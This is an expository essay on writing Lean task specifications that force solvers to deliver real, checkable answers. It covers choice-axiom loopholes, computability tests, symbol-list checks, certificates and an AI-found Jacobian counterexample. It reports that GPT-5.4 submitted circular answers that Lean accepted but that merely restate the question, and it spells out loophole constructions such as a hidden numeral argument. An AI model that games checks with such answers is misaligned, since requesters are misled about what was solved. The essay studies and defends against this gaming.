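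For a yes-or-no question about a claim Q, one template requires a member of the type `PSum Q (¬Q)`. Such a member is either a proof of Q labeled "left" or a proof of "not Q" labeled "right". The type resembles the proposition "Q or not Q", but the label is data, so a program can read which side the solver chose. Other templates cover multiple-choice questions. In one, the solver returns a list of exactly the true options.

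Hirtz and colleagues propose the templates for future benchmarks. They argue that a classical proof cannot be turned into data because it is a proof of a proposition, so the solver has to produce a real witness. They describe the `PSum` template as a guarantee against the use of excluded middle.

### How the choice axiom fills every gap

That argument overlooks Lean's axiom of choice, which turns a proof that a type has a member into a member of that type. Lean's *Axioms and Computation*, a tutorial chapter, calls the axiom "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation". With it, a solver can take the Fermat proof that 91 has a factor and complete both of the stricter specifications:

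```lean
-- Paired target
noncomputable def factorWithProof : {n : Nat // P n} :=
  Classical.indefiniteDescription P exists_factor

-- Separate definition
noncomputable def factor : Nat := Classical.choose exists_factor
theorem factor_ok : P factor := Classical.choose_spec exists_factor
```

The axiom doesn't lead to the contradiction 7 = 13, because it returns the same unspecified number whichever proof it receives. One can prove that `factor` is 7 or 13, but not which one. Although the requester asked for a number, they are in the same position as with the proof about √2^√2.

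Yang and colleagues write that their template puts up a "strict syntactic barrier" against such shortcuts. The definition receives only the parameters of the problem, such as A and b, and not the condition or a proof that a solution exists. But this restricts only the inputs. Nothing stops the solver from writing the condition into the body of the definition:

```lean
noncomputable def factor : Nat := Classical.epsilon P
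theorem factor_ok : P factor := Classical.epsilon_spec exists_factor
```

The function `epsilon`, named after Hilbert's operator, returns some object with the given property if one exists. This `factor` is a circular answer, and existence has to be proved only in the theorem that follows. A solver could answer the matrix problem in the same way, with "some x at which the function is smallest", and then prove that a minimum exists. The prompt that Yang and colleagues gave their models includes the instruction "Do NOT use the problem itself to answer it", which would be unnecessary if the template prevented circular answers.

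The templates of Hirtz and colleagues have the same weakness. The following definition fills the `PSum` template for every claim Q, including the continuum hypothesis:

```lean
noncomputable def side (Q : Prop) : PSum Q (¬Q) :=
  match Classical.propDecidable Q with
  | .isTrue h  => .inl h
  | .isFalse h => .inr h
```

This also follows from a lemma in Lean's library. According to LeanSearch, a search tool for the library, the lemma states that a type of this kind has a member exactly when at least one of its two sides does. By excluded middle, one side has a member, and choice then supplies a member of the whole type. Hirtz and colleagues warn about the choice axiom in a note on another template, which uses Lean's type `Decidable Q`, and they recommend a purpose-built answer type instead. But the Lean tutorial describes `Decidable Q` as equivalent to a choice between a proof of Q and a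 proof of "not Q", so changing the type doesn't help.

A solver can also satisfy the list template without finding a root, though this takes a little more work. It can prove that x² − 4 = 0 has finitely many solutions, because every non-zero polynomial has finitely many roots, and then use the library's noncomputable functions to turn the finite set of solutions into a list.

### Requiring the object to be computable

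In all these examples the solver had to write the word `noncomputable`. If we remove it, Lean rejects the definition because it cannot produce a program for it:

```lean
def factor : Nat := Classical.choose exists_factor  -- Lean reports an error
def factor : Nat := 7                               -- Lean accepts this
```

So the separate definition and the paired target force the solver to deliver the object, provided that the data part must also be a computable definition. The plain `def` in both groups' templates doesn't guarantee this, because the solver may be allowed to add the word `noncomputable`, or the file may contain a `noncomputable section`, in which Lean adds it automatically. The last stage of Sage organises such sections when it tidies the file. The *Formal Conjectures* rule doesn't cover computability either. It accepts a solution if Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepts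 it and it uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones. Choice is one of the three, and the kernel doesn't check whether a definition can run.

The requester should therefore state the requirement explicitly and test it from a separate file, where the solver cannot change the settings:

```lean
#eval factor               -- separate definition: prints 7
#eval factorWithProof.val  -- paired target: prints 7
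```

Lean reports an error here if the number depends on the choice axiom. When the task is to give a rule, the requester can instead write a small program that applies the rule to a few inputs. This test does not exclude every circular answer. A solver could define `factor` as "the first number from 2 upwards that divides 91", which is a valid program and returns 7. For a number with 600 digits, the program would still compile but would take too long to be useful, so the requester also needs to limit the running time.

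Rejecting every solution that uses the choice axiom would rule out far too much, although the check would be simple because Lean can list the axioms behind any definition. Lean derives excluded middle from the choice axiom, so an ordinary proof by cases or by contradiction may depend on it, as may anything that relies on such a proof. Spiegel (2025), in *minFac is computable but depends on choice*, noticed this with the library function that finds the smallest factor of a number. The function runs, yet Lean lists choice among its axioms. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained that the part that calculates the factor doesn't use the axiom, but the proof that the calculation always ends does. Under a blanket ban, a requester would have to refuse `Nat.minFac 91` as an answer, although it evaluates to 7.

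The computability requirement avoids this problem because it applies only to the object. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean requires the word `noncomputable` only where code outside the proofs relies on an axiom, so the proof may still be classical.

But running a program does not check the proof that comes with it. Buzzard's example in the same thread adds a false axiom, that every number is less than 9, and uses it to pair the number 37 with a proof that 37 is less than 9. Lean compiles this and prints 37. The requester therefore needs to require that the object be computable and that the proof use only the standard axioms, which include choice. Tools for checking submissions can enforce the restriction on axioms.

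Computability is a poor test for answers that are real numbers. Lean's library defines the inverse of a real matrix noncomputably, so a requester who insisted on a computable definition would reject A⁻¹b, the answer that Yang and colleagues want. Even division of real numbers is noncomputable. One of their problems asks for the point that minimizes a function of three variables, each between −1 and 1. The answer is (1, ½, −1), but it would not compile if the solver wrote ½ as the real number 1 divided by the real number 2. In this case the requester can ask for three rational numbers and a proof that the corresponding real numbers give the minimum. That change doesn't help with A⁻¹b for an arbitrary real matrix, so there the requester has to allow noncomputable definitions and exclude `choose` and `epsilon` by restricting the symbols that may appear in the answer.

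## Stating which expressions count as an answer

The triangle problem with the answer 245 comes from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A contestant who answered "the smallest AB that meets the conditions" would get no credit, although the answer isn't false. Lean has no such rule about the form of an answer, so a requester has to state which expressions count, for example by listing the symbols that an answer may contain. An answer is admissible if it uses only the listed symbols.

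### One triangle, four submissions

Let x be AB, y be AC and z be AI, which equals CI by symmetry. The perimeters 2x + y and y + 2z are in the ratio 125 to 6, so

6(2x + y) = 125(y + 2z).

The line AI halves the angle at A. Perpendiculars from B and I both meet AC at its midpoint, so cos A = y/(2x) and cos(A/2) = y/(2z). Putting these into cos A = 2cos²(A/2) − 1 gives

z²(2x + y) = xy².

The values 245, 10 and 7 satisfy both equations, since 6 · 500 = 125 · 24 = 3,000 and 49 · 500 = 245 · 100 = 24,500. No smaller whole numbers work. With r = z/y, eliminating x gives 500r³ + 250r² − 250r − 119 = 0, which factors as (10r − 7)(50r² + 60r + 17) = 0. The second factor is positive for every positive r, so r = 7/10, and then x/y = 49/2. The three lengths are therefore in the ratio 245 : 10 : 7. Since these numbers have no common factor, every whole-number solution is a multiple of them.

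Sun and colleagues use this problem to show how Lean can accept a correct but empty answer. Their target is an existence theorem, slightly rearranged here:

```lean
def Good (x : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ y z, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ y < 2 * x ∧
    z^2 * (2 * x + y) = x * y^2 ∧
    6 * (2 * x + y) = 125 * (y + 2 * z)

theorem least_side : ∃ answer, IsLeast {x | Good x} answer := by sorry
```

`IsLeast` means that the answer is in the set and that nothing in the set is smaller. A solver could submit any of the following:

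- **A bare existence proof.** The solver shows that 490 meets the conditions and adds that every non-empty set of whole numbers has a least member. The proof doesn't say which number that is.
- **"The least number with the property".** In Lean this is `sInf {x | Good x}`. It is a circular answer, and the solver again only has to prove that some number meets the conditions.
- **A search program.** It tries x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, tests every possible y and z for each x, and returns the first x that works. Since 490 works, the search must end.
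- **245.** Now the solver has to prove that no smaller number works. The Lean proof that Sun and colleagues print assumes that x is at most 244. The first equation, rewritten as 12x = 119y + 250z, then forces y to be at most 24 and z at most 11, and Lean checks the 264 remaining pairs.

| Submission | Lean accepts the proof | The answer runs | The answer is a numeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare existence proof | Yes | No answer to run | No |
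| `sInf {x \| Good x}` | Yes | No | No |
| Search program | Yes | Yes, and prints 245 | No |
| 245 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### When an expression computes to a numeral

A constructive version of the bare existence proof would have to provide a way to compute the number. The search program does this, because there are only finitely many y and z to test for each x.

Purely constructive type theories, such as Martin-Löf's, offer a general guarantee of this kind, called canonicity. The entry *canonical form* in nLab, an online mathematics wiki, defines canonicity as the property that every closed expression, meaning one with no variables waiting for a value, computes to a canonical form. For a natural number, the canonical form is a numeral, so 2 + 3 computes to 5 and the search program computes to 245.

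Added axioms can break this guarantee, because an axiom asserts that a type has a member but gives no rule for computing with it. With excluded middle as an axiom, we can define a number that is 0 if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true and 1 if it is false. A program can't compute this number, because the axiom asserts that the conjecture is either true or false without specifying which. nLab calls such an expression a stuck term. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would let us prove that the expression equals 0, but the expression still would not compute to 0. Lean's `sInf` for natural numbers gets stuck in the same way, because its definition uses classical logic to decide whether the set has any members.

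Some axioms can be added without preventing any closed expression for a natural number from computing to a numeral. *Negative consistent axioms can be postulated without loss of canonicity* (Coquand, Danielsson and colleagues, 2013) shows this for consistent axioms of the form "not B". Such an axiom is a function that turns any member of B into a contradiction. A computation could get stuck on it only after supplying a member of B, and if B had a member, the axiom would be inconsistent. One can therefore safely add the axiom that excluded middle is not refutable.

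Whether a principle produces stuck terms can also depend on how it is added to the system. The univalence axiom, which roughly says that equivalent types are equal, produces them when it is simply assumed in Martin-Löf's theory. In cubical type theory it is a theorem with its own rules of computation, and Huber (2016) proved in *Canonicity for Cubical Type Theory* that natural numbers there still compute to numerals.

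### Programs that restate the question

Canonicity guarantees that a computation will end in a numeral, but not that it will end soon. It also guarantees nothing about an answer that is a rule or a formula, which can restate the question and still run.

A 1990 Putnam problem defines a sequence by T₀ = 2, T₁ = 3, T₂ = 6 and, from n = 3 on,

Tₙ = (n + 4)Tₙ₋₁ − 4nTₙ₋₂ + (4n − 8)Tₙ₋₃.

The problem is to find a formula Tₙ = Aₙ + Bₙ, where A and B are well-known sequences. The answer is n! + 2ⁿ. The Lean version requires only two sequences that add up to T. A solver could let A be a program that computes T from the rule above and let B be 0 throughout. Both sequences are computable and the proof is easy, but this answer tells the requester nothing beyond the rule they already had.

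As the matrix problem showed, requiring the answer to run is too strict for real numbers. It would exclude √2 and also π, which Lean's library defines as twice a zero of the cosine function, using the axiom of choice to select the zero. Another Putnam problem asks for the integral of ln(x + 1)/(x² + 1) from 0 to 1, which is (π ln 2)/8. Neither the integral nor (π ln 2)/8 is computable in Lean, so the test rejects both, although a reader can immediately see that (π ln 2)/8 is the answer because it contains no integral sign.

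### Checking the symbols in an answer

Sun and colleagues turned this difference into an automatic check, as part of a system called Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove. The check works as follows:

1. Each problem gets a list of allowed symbols. For AIME problems the list contains only numerals. For two other groups of contest problems it also contains arithmetic, powers, square roots, π and the exponential function. Putnam problems add factorials, greatest common divisors, rounding, logarithms, trigonometry and more. The type of the answer can extend the list, for instance with the symbols for pairs when the answer is a pair.
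2. The system compares the list with the known correct answer, to make sure that it doesn't exclude it.
3. When a solver has proved the existence theorem, a tool finds the expression that the proof supplies for "there is". An ordinary Lean definition cannot take this expression out of the proof, but the tool is a Lean metaprogram, a program that treats the proof itself as data.
4. The tool breaks the expression into its parts and records every symbol it finds. It skips symbols that Lean inserts for its own bookkeeping. It handles "for all" separately because this is part of Lean's grammar and has no name that could appear on a list.
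5. If every recorded symbol is on the list, the answer is admissible.

The tool doesn't check the definitions of listed symbols, so π can pass even though its definition uses the choice axiom. A solver can't exploit this by giving a circular answer a new name, because the new name won't be on the list.

Putnam 2023 B2 illustrates the check. The problem is to find the smallest number of 1s that a positive multiple of 2023 can have in binary. The answer is 3. Every multiple of 2023 is a multiple of 7. Powers of 2 leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so neither a power of 2 nor the sum of two different ones is a multiple of 7. This rules out one or two 1s. Three are enough because 2²⁷⁷ + 2⁸ + 1 is a multiple of 2023.

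GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, skipped all of this. It answered with Lean's expression for "the least x such that some positive multiple of 2023 has x ones in binary". The theorem states that the answer equals this same expression, so proving it only required showing that the expression equals itself. Of the ten symbols the tool found in the answer, three were on the list (multiplication, numerals and the function that gives a number's binary digits). The other seven were not, including the symbols for "the least", "the set of all" and "there is".

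Their description leaves one gap. The tool follows only the arguments that a symbol takes openly, and a Lean numeral also has a hidden argument that fixes what the numeral means in a given type. A solver could supply its own:

```lean
@OfNat.ofNat Nat 0 ⟨sInf {x | Good x}⟩
```

Lean would normally display this expression as 0, but its value is the least number with the property. A tool that reads only the open arguments would find a numeral and accept it. Sun and colleagues inspected the accepted answers by hand, so this doesn't affect their results. A requester who wants a whole number can exclude this expression, which doesn't run, by also requiring an answer that runs.

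### How often solvers restate the question

Sun and colleagues tested the check on 346 Putnam problems and on 75 problems from 2026 contests in the MathArena collection. They compared their system with two models working alone. The table separates solutions that passed both Lean and the symbol check from those that passed only Lean.

| Solver | Putnam: admissible | Putnam: only Lean accepts | MathArena: admissible | MathArena: only Lean accepts |
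|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 134 | 13 | 19 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 7 | 99 | 7 | 18 |
| Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove | 17 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Without the check, GPT-5.4 would appear to have solved 142 Putnam problems instead of 8. GPT-5.4 had only 4 attempts per problem, while the other two solvers had 32, so the Putnam columns do not show which solver is best. The zeros for Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove occur because it sends an answer to Goedel-Prover only if the answer's symbols are admissible. Before that step, it has GPT-5.4 write small search programs and propose an answer. For the triangle problem, the model found 245 with a Python search and then submitted the numeral.

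Some of the 134 solutions may not be circular, because the check also rejects informative answers that use an unlisted symbol, and Sun and colleagues describe inspecting only the solutions that passed. The models also may not have ignored instructions. The only instruction in the printed prompt for writing proofs is to complete the Lean code, and a circular answer does that. The lesson for requesters is the same either way, because most specifications provide only the bare theorem.

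The first versions of the lists covered the correct answer for all 75 MathArena problems but for only 301 of the 346 Putnam problems. Sun and colleagues corrected the lists for the other 45 by hand. Of these 45 problems, 25 needed "for all" or "there is" in the answer, 20 needed a way to describe a set by a condition, and a few needed sums, products or rare constants. Some needed more than one of these.

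These additions make the check weaker. Suppose the question is which real numbers satisfy x² − 5x + 6 > 0. The expected answer is "x < 2 or x > 3", so the list must let the solver describe a set by a condition. If the list also contains ordinary arithmetic, the solver can restate the question by returning the set of all x with x² − 5x + 6 > 0. The check works well when the question contains a symbol that a good answer doesn't need. A 1965 Putnam problem asks for which x a certain sequence has a limit, and the answer is every x ≥ 0. The list for this problem lets the solver describe a set by a condition, but it has no symbol for limits, so a restatement of the question fails the check.

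Sun and colleagues could find the 45 bad lists because they knew the answers. Without the answers, a requester might exclude the right one and never find out. For some open problems this isn't a worry. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. A requester can tell that the answer should be a numeral without knowing which one.

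### Comparing an answer with a known one

If the requester already knows the answer, as in a benchmark, they can also exclude circular answers by accepting only expressions that are easy to prove equal to the known answer. Equality alone is not enough, because a circular answer also equals the known one. For example, "the least AB" equals 245, but proving this requires solving the problem.

In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count an expression as an answer if Lean can prove it equal to the known answer using only five standard automatic procedures, which simplify arithmetic, rearrange algebra and look for simple rewrites. They tested this rule on 300 answers that language models had written in ordinary mathematical notation and that people had marked right or wrong. The rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected four right ones. In two of these cases, another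 program had extracted the wrong part of the model's text. In the third, the model had rounded 7/15 to 0.4667. In the fourth, it had written the equation of an ellipse as x²/3 + y²/4 − 1 = 0, while the known answer had the 1 on the other side.

That sample provides little evidence about circular answers, which are rare when people or models write for human readers. The Lean experiments in the same paper are more relevant. Four provers each solved at most one of 324 Putnam problems. But for 17% to 41% of the problems, depending on the prover, they submitted answers that the comparison rejected even though the proofs were valid. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues found by checking symbols. The rejected answers that Liu, Zheng and colleagues print include the set of all x with x² − 5x + 6 > 0 and, for a problem whose known answer was 17/21, a long sum copied from the question.

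*CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, limits the length of the proof instead. If two automatic procedures fail to prove that the submitted answer equals the known one, the solver may try, but its proof can have at most 42 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks. This lets a solver defend an answer such as 10/20 when the known answer is 1/2. Without the limit, a solver could submit a trivial answer, see the known one in the second round and only then do the mathematics needed to prove them equal. The benchmark also has a stricter version that accepts only equalities Lean can verify by unfolding definitions and computing. Both versions gave the same scores, because the models' answers were either exactly right or entirely wrong.

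Neither limit reliably excludes a search program. Canonicity means that a closed constructive expression for a number equals a numeral by computation alone, and a proof that computes both sides is one of the easiest to write. If the search is short enough for Lean to finish, the comparison may accept the program as equal to 245, even though the symbol check would reject it.

Comparison with a known answer is also unreliable when a question has more than one correct answer. If the task is to find a factor of 91 and the known answer is 7, comparison rejects 13. Because it checks only the final answer, it misses a faulty construction behind a correct number. *ComBench* (2026), another combinatorics benchmark, therefore runs code to check the colourings, set families and counterexamples that solvers construct.

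### Useless answers in allowed symbols

Both methods reject some answers that a requester could use. The AIME list contains no multiplication sign, so it excludes 5 · 49. Liu, Zheng and colleagues report rejecting (√180)/2 under their rule when the known answer was 3√5, and they consider the rejection correct because the solver hadn't simplified enough. A requester who only wants the value might disagree. If an approximation such as 0.4667 is good enough, the best remedy is to change the condition to ask for a number within 0.0001 of the exact value. The solver can then prove that 0.4667 is correct without anyone having to relax the comparison.

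Useless answers are harder to exclude. Suppose N is the product of two different primes and the requester wants one of them. Here is a correct answer:

gcd(N, ⌊√N⌋!)

If N is two different primes multiplied together, the smaller prime is the greatest common divisor of N and the product of all whole numbers up to √N. Only the smaller prime is below √N, so only it divides that product. For N = 91 the formula gives gcd(91, 9!) = 7. Every symbol in the formula is on the Putnam list, and Lean can compile it. But if N has 600 digits, the product has more factors than any computer could multiply, and the requester learns nothing new about N from the formula. A list with only numerals would exclude it.

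In a milder case of the sequence problem, a solver could offer Aₙ = n! + 2ⁿ and Bₙ = 0. This passes the symbol check and gives the requester a real formula for T, but it does not meet the request for two well-known sequences.

### What the requester can already identify

Whether a sequence is "well-known" depends on the people who will read the answer, so it can't be defined by properties of the sequences alone. Philosophers of language have met the same difficulty with ordinary questions. Cross and Roelofsen (2013) consider the question of who was President of the USA in 1978. "Someone over three inches tall was" is true, but most theorists would not call it an answer, though at least one, David Braun, would call it a correct answer.

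The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed in the 1970s that a good answer depends on what the person asking already knows. His formula for knowing who someone is, which Maria Aloni discusses, is

∃x □(x = t).

Here t is a description such as "the President in 1978", and □ means "in every situation that fits what this person knows". The formula says that t picks out the same individual in all those situations. "The least AB" fails this test for a requester who hasn't solved the problem, because as far as they know it could be 245 or 120. The numeral 245 passes. (The formula needs some stretching to cover mathematics, since the situations in which the least AB is 120 are not really possible. The requester just can't rule them out yet.)

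The test also depends on how the person needs to identify the object. Aloni and Jacinto, in *Knowing who*, imagine that John faces two face-down cards, the Ace of Hearts and the Ace of Spades, and wins ten euros if he picks the Ace of Spades. He knows which card wins if the question is whether he understands the rules, but not if he is about to pick one, because he can't tell whether the winning card is on the left or the right. In Aloni's (1999) theory of questions, each context supplies a way of identifying things, and what counts as an answer depends on it.

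A list of allowed symbols does the same job for a formal task, by recording which expressions the requester can already use. For the AIME these are numerals. For the integral they include π and logarithms, which the requester can look up or approximate even though Lean can't run them. But a numeral isn't always the most useful form. Suppose someone asks for a number with exactly two prime factors, each 300 digits long. An answer written as p · q shows the factors. If the solver multiplies them and sends the 600-digit numeral instead, the requester may never recover the factors, and so may be unable to confirm that the number is what they asked for.

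## Making sure the delivered object can be checked

We can decide whether a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes by trying every possible divisor, but this would take far too long. If the solver also sends the two primes, a computer can multiply them and test each for primality in moments. Extra data of this kind is called a certificate. Before setting a task, the requester should ask whether P(x) is decidable for a given x. If it isn't, or if deciding it would take too long, the task should also ask for a certificate.

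In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines a genie that may answer a question only by pointing to evidence that any competent person can check without trusting the genie. One of his sample questions is where the Ark of the Covenant is. Ernest Davis objected in the comments that even someone who dug up the right remains couldn't verify that they were the Ark. If the condition P(x) is formal, the evidence to ask for depends on what it takes to settle it.

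| What settles P(x) | Example | Certificate to demand |
|---|---|---|
| A finite calculation | x is a factor of 91 | None, since the requester can divide |
| A further object | x is a program that stops | The number of steps it takes |
| A proof about infinitely many cases | x is a formula for every term of a sequence | A proof that covers every term |
| No test that works for every x | x is a program that returns a larger number for every input | A proof about this particular program |

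The wording of a condition can make it seem harder to check than it is. For example, "(t + 1)² = t² + 2t + 1 for every number t" covers infinitely many numbers, but we can verify it by expanding the left side.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. But if the solver says that a program stops after 5,000 steps, the requester can check this by running it for 5,000 steps. A program that runs forever has no such number, so this kind of certificate can only confirm that a program stops.

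The 1990 Putnam sequence needs a proof. The answer was Tₙ = n! + 2ⁿ, and a check of the first million terms would leave infinitely many unchecked. The first three terms are right, since 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 4 = 6. For the later terms, we can put n! and 2ⁿ into the rule separately, because the rule only adds up multiples of earlier terms:

(n + 4)(n − 1)! − 4n(n − 2)! + (4n − 8)(n − 3)! = (n − 2)! · [(n + 4)(n − 1) − 4n + 4] = (n − 2)! · (n − 1)n = n!

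(n + 4)2ⁿ⁻¹ − 4n · 2ⁿ⁻² + (4n − 8)2ⁿ⁻³ = 2ⁿ⁻³ · (4n + 16 − 8n + 4n − 8) = 2ⁿ

By induction, the formula holds for every n, and these two lines are the certificate.

The same condition can need different certificates for different objects. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. A counterexample's sequence might enter a loop that doesn't contain 1, and then the loop would be the certificate. But the sequence might instead grow forever, and computing more steps would never confirm that. Aaronson noted that a Collatz counterexample could take inordinately long to verify, so it would not be safe to ask his genie for one.

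### Algorithms that certify their answers

Some programs produce a certificate with every answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe a program that takes an input x and returns an answer y together with a certificate w. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, then verifies that w proves y correct for x. (They also call w a "witness", a word that elsewhere in these pages means the requested object.)

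McConnell and colleagues' first example is two-colouring a graph. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges, and the question is whether every node can be coloured red or green so that each edge joins a red node to a green one. An ordinary program returns "yes" or "no". They argue that this answer alone gives the user no real information about the graph. A certifying program returns a colouring for "yes" and a cycle with an odd number of edges for "no". The cycle proves that no colouring exists, because colours would have to alternate along it, which is impossible when its length is odd.

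For a graph in one connected piece, the program works like this:

1. Colour any node red and call it the root.
2. Take a coloured node, give each of its uncoloured neighbours the other colour, and record where each neighbour got its colour. Repeat until every node has a colour.
3. Look at every edge. If the two ends always differ, return the colouring.
4. If some edge has two ends of the same colour, follow the records from both ends back to the root. The two paths and the edge make an odd cycle.

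In a ring of five nodes numbered 1 to 5, suppose node 1 is the red root. Nodes 2 and 5 become green, so nodes 3 and 4 become red, and the edge 3–4 joins two red nodes. The paths 3–2–1 and 4–5–1 have two edges each, so with the edge 3–4 they make a cycle of five. In general, two nodes of the same colour are either both an even number of steps from the root or both an odd number, so their paths to the root have an even total length, and adding the edge between them makes it odd. If the paths merge before they reach the root, we can drop the shared part from both, and the length stays odd.

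To check a "no", the requester confirms that the edges exist, that they form a cycle and that their number is odd. The requester needs to know only that an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. This is easier to prove than the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, which the solver relies on to be sure of finding a certificate. The program can be complicated, or even wrong in places, because the checker will reject any bad answer.

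This is the constructive reading of "P or not P" put into practice: the program chooses a side and supplies the evidence for it. A certificate can also replace a claim about infinitely many rivals in a "find the best" task. The greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7, and the certificate is the pair 2 and −5, because

2 · 91 − 5 · 35 = 7.

Since 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7, any number that divides both 91 and 35 also divides 7, so it can't be larger than 7. Euclid's algorithm finds the multipliers 2 and −5 with little extra work.

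McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher took up the idea after they found a bug in their software library's program for testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges. For many other problems, nobody has found a good certificate. For example, a three-colouring is as easy to check as a two-colouring, but no known kind of short certificate works for every graph that has no three-colouring.

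The requester should also watch for assumptions about the input. For example, someone may believe that a graph has a two-colouring and ask only for the colouring. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm strongly certifying if it always stops and proves either that its output is right or that the assumption was wrong, and indicates which. A weakly certifying algorithm may run forever when the assumption is wrong, and its certificate proves only that one of the two alternatives holds. The requester then doesn't know which, as in the √2^√2 argument, which gives two candidate pairs without showing which one works. Every deterministic program with a formal correctness proof can be made weakly certifying while slowing it by at most a constant factor, but some problems have no strongly certifying algorithm. It is therefore worth checking the assumption first, if possible, and otherwise asking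 for either the output or evidence that the assumption is wrong.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026 an AI system helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, with an object that fits on three lines. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces the conjecture to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and, in its present form, to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. It concerns maps from points to points in which each new coordinate is a polynomial in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is a number calculated from its derivatives at a point, and if it isn't zero, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere.

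Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, Anthropic's AI system, with work that led to the map. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

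b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Two points go to the same place. At (0, 0, −1/4), only the first term of a is left, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

a = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to two different points, so this map has no inverse.

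It remains to check that the determinant is constant. When x = 0, the derivatives of a, b and c with respect to x, y and z are

| | by x | by y | by z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| b | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The determinant is the sum of all products of three entries that share no row or column, each taken with a plus or minus sign. Only one of these products, 1 · 1 · 2, contains no zero, and its sign is minus, so the determinant is −2 for all y and z. For other values of x the expansion is longer, but a computer algebra program computes it immediately, and everything except the −2 cancels.

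The claim that no polynomial map undoes this one is about infinitely many maps, but the colliding points let anyone check it with a few lines of arithmetic, so they serve as the certificate. In principle, someone could have refuted the conjecture by deriving a contradiction from it without producing a map, as in Kolmogorov's example about Fermat's Last Theorem. Other mathematicians would then have had to follow the whole argument. Since they had the map and the points instead, they didn't need to know how Claude had worked or whether its reasoning was sound.

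Checking the map was far easier than finding it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) calculates that the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must vanish. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

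Ramos and colleagues checked the map in Isabelle, another proof checker. They also proved that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open in dimension two. A formal proof also confirmed the result against a Lean statement that the *Formal Conjectures* project had written before the announcement, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the counterexample.

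### How a search recovers the witness

A brute-force search would eventually have found a counterexample. It could list every combination of a polynomial map with rational coefficients and two rational points, and test them one at a time. Since a counterexample of this form exists, the search must end. More generally, if some natural number meets a decidable condition, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will find one that does.

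In Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, this search is the function `Nat.find`. It takes a proof that some number has a decidable property and returns the smallest such number. With the condition from the factor task, we first give Lean the means to decide it:

```lean
instance : DecidablePred P := fun n =>
  inferInstanceAs (Decidable (1 < n ∧ n < 91 ∧ n ∣ 91))

#eval Nat.find exists_factor  -- prints 7
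```

This works even if the proof of `exists_factor` is the Fermat argument, which identifies no factor. It also doesn't break Lean's rule against reading a number out of a proof, because the program finds 7 by testing and uses the proof only to guarantee that the testing will end. The program would still find 7 if the proof were based on 13.

Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.ConstructiveEpsilon*, part of a proof checker formerly called Coq, shows how a proof can provide that guarantee without revealing a number. It defines a termination certificate for n as either a proof of P(n) or a termination certificate for n + 1. From a proof that some number satisfies P, one can build a certificate for 0. The program tests P(0) and stops if it holds. Otherwise, the certificate for 0 must contain one for 1, and the program continues from there. Since the certificate is finite, the search must end. Rocq extends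 the method to every type whose members can be numbered, including pairs, lists and polynomials with rational coefficients.

Suppose we have a still weaker premise, that it is impossible for every n to fail the test. If the test is decidable, Markov's principle, named after the Russian constructivist Andrei Markov, lets us conclude that some n passes. We find it by the same search, and the argument that the search ends is that it cannot run forever. Markov's school accepted this argument, while Brouwer's followers generally reject it because the premise gives no indication of how long the search will take, and Bishop did without it. The question doesn't arise in Lean, because excluded middle turns the premise into an ordinary existence proof and `Nat.find` can then run.

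If a condition on whole numbers is decidable, a requester who accepts a classical proof that some number meets it can still find such a number by searching, though the search may take too long to be useful.

### Where the search gets stuck

`Nat.find` must be able to test each number before moving on to the next. Suppose the condition on n is "n = 0 and the continuum hypothesis is true, or n = 1 and it is false". By excluded middle, one of the two numbers meets this condition. But a search can't get past 0, because no calculation decides whether 0 meets it. Searching through all proofs from ZFC doesn't help either, because none of them settles the hypothesis.

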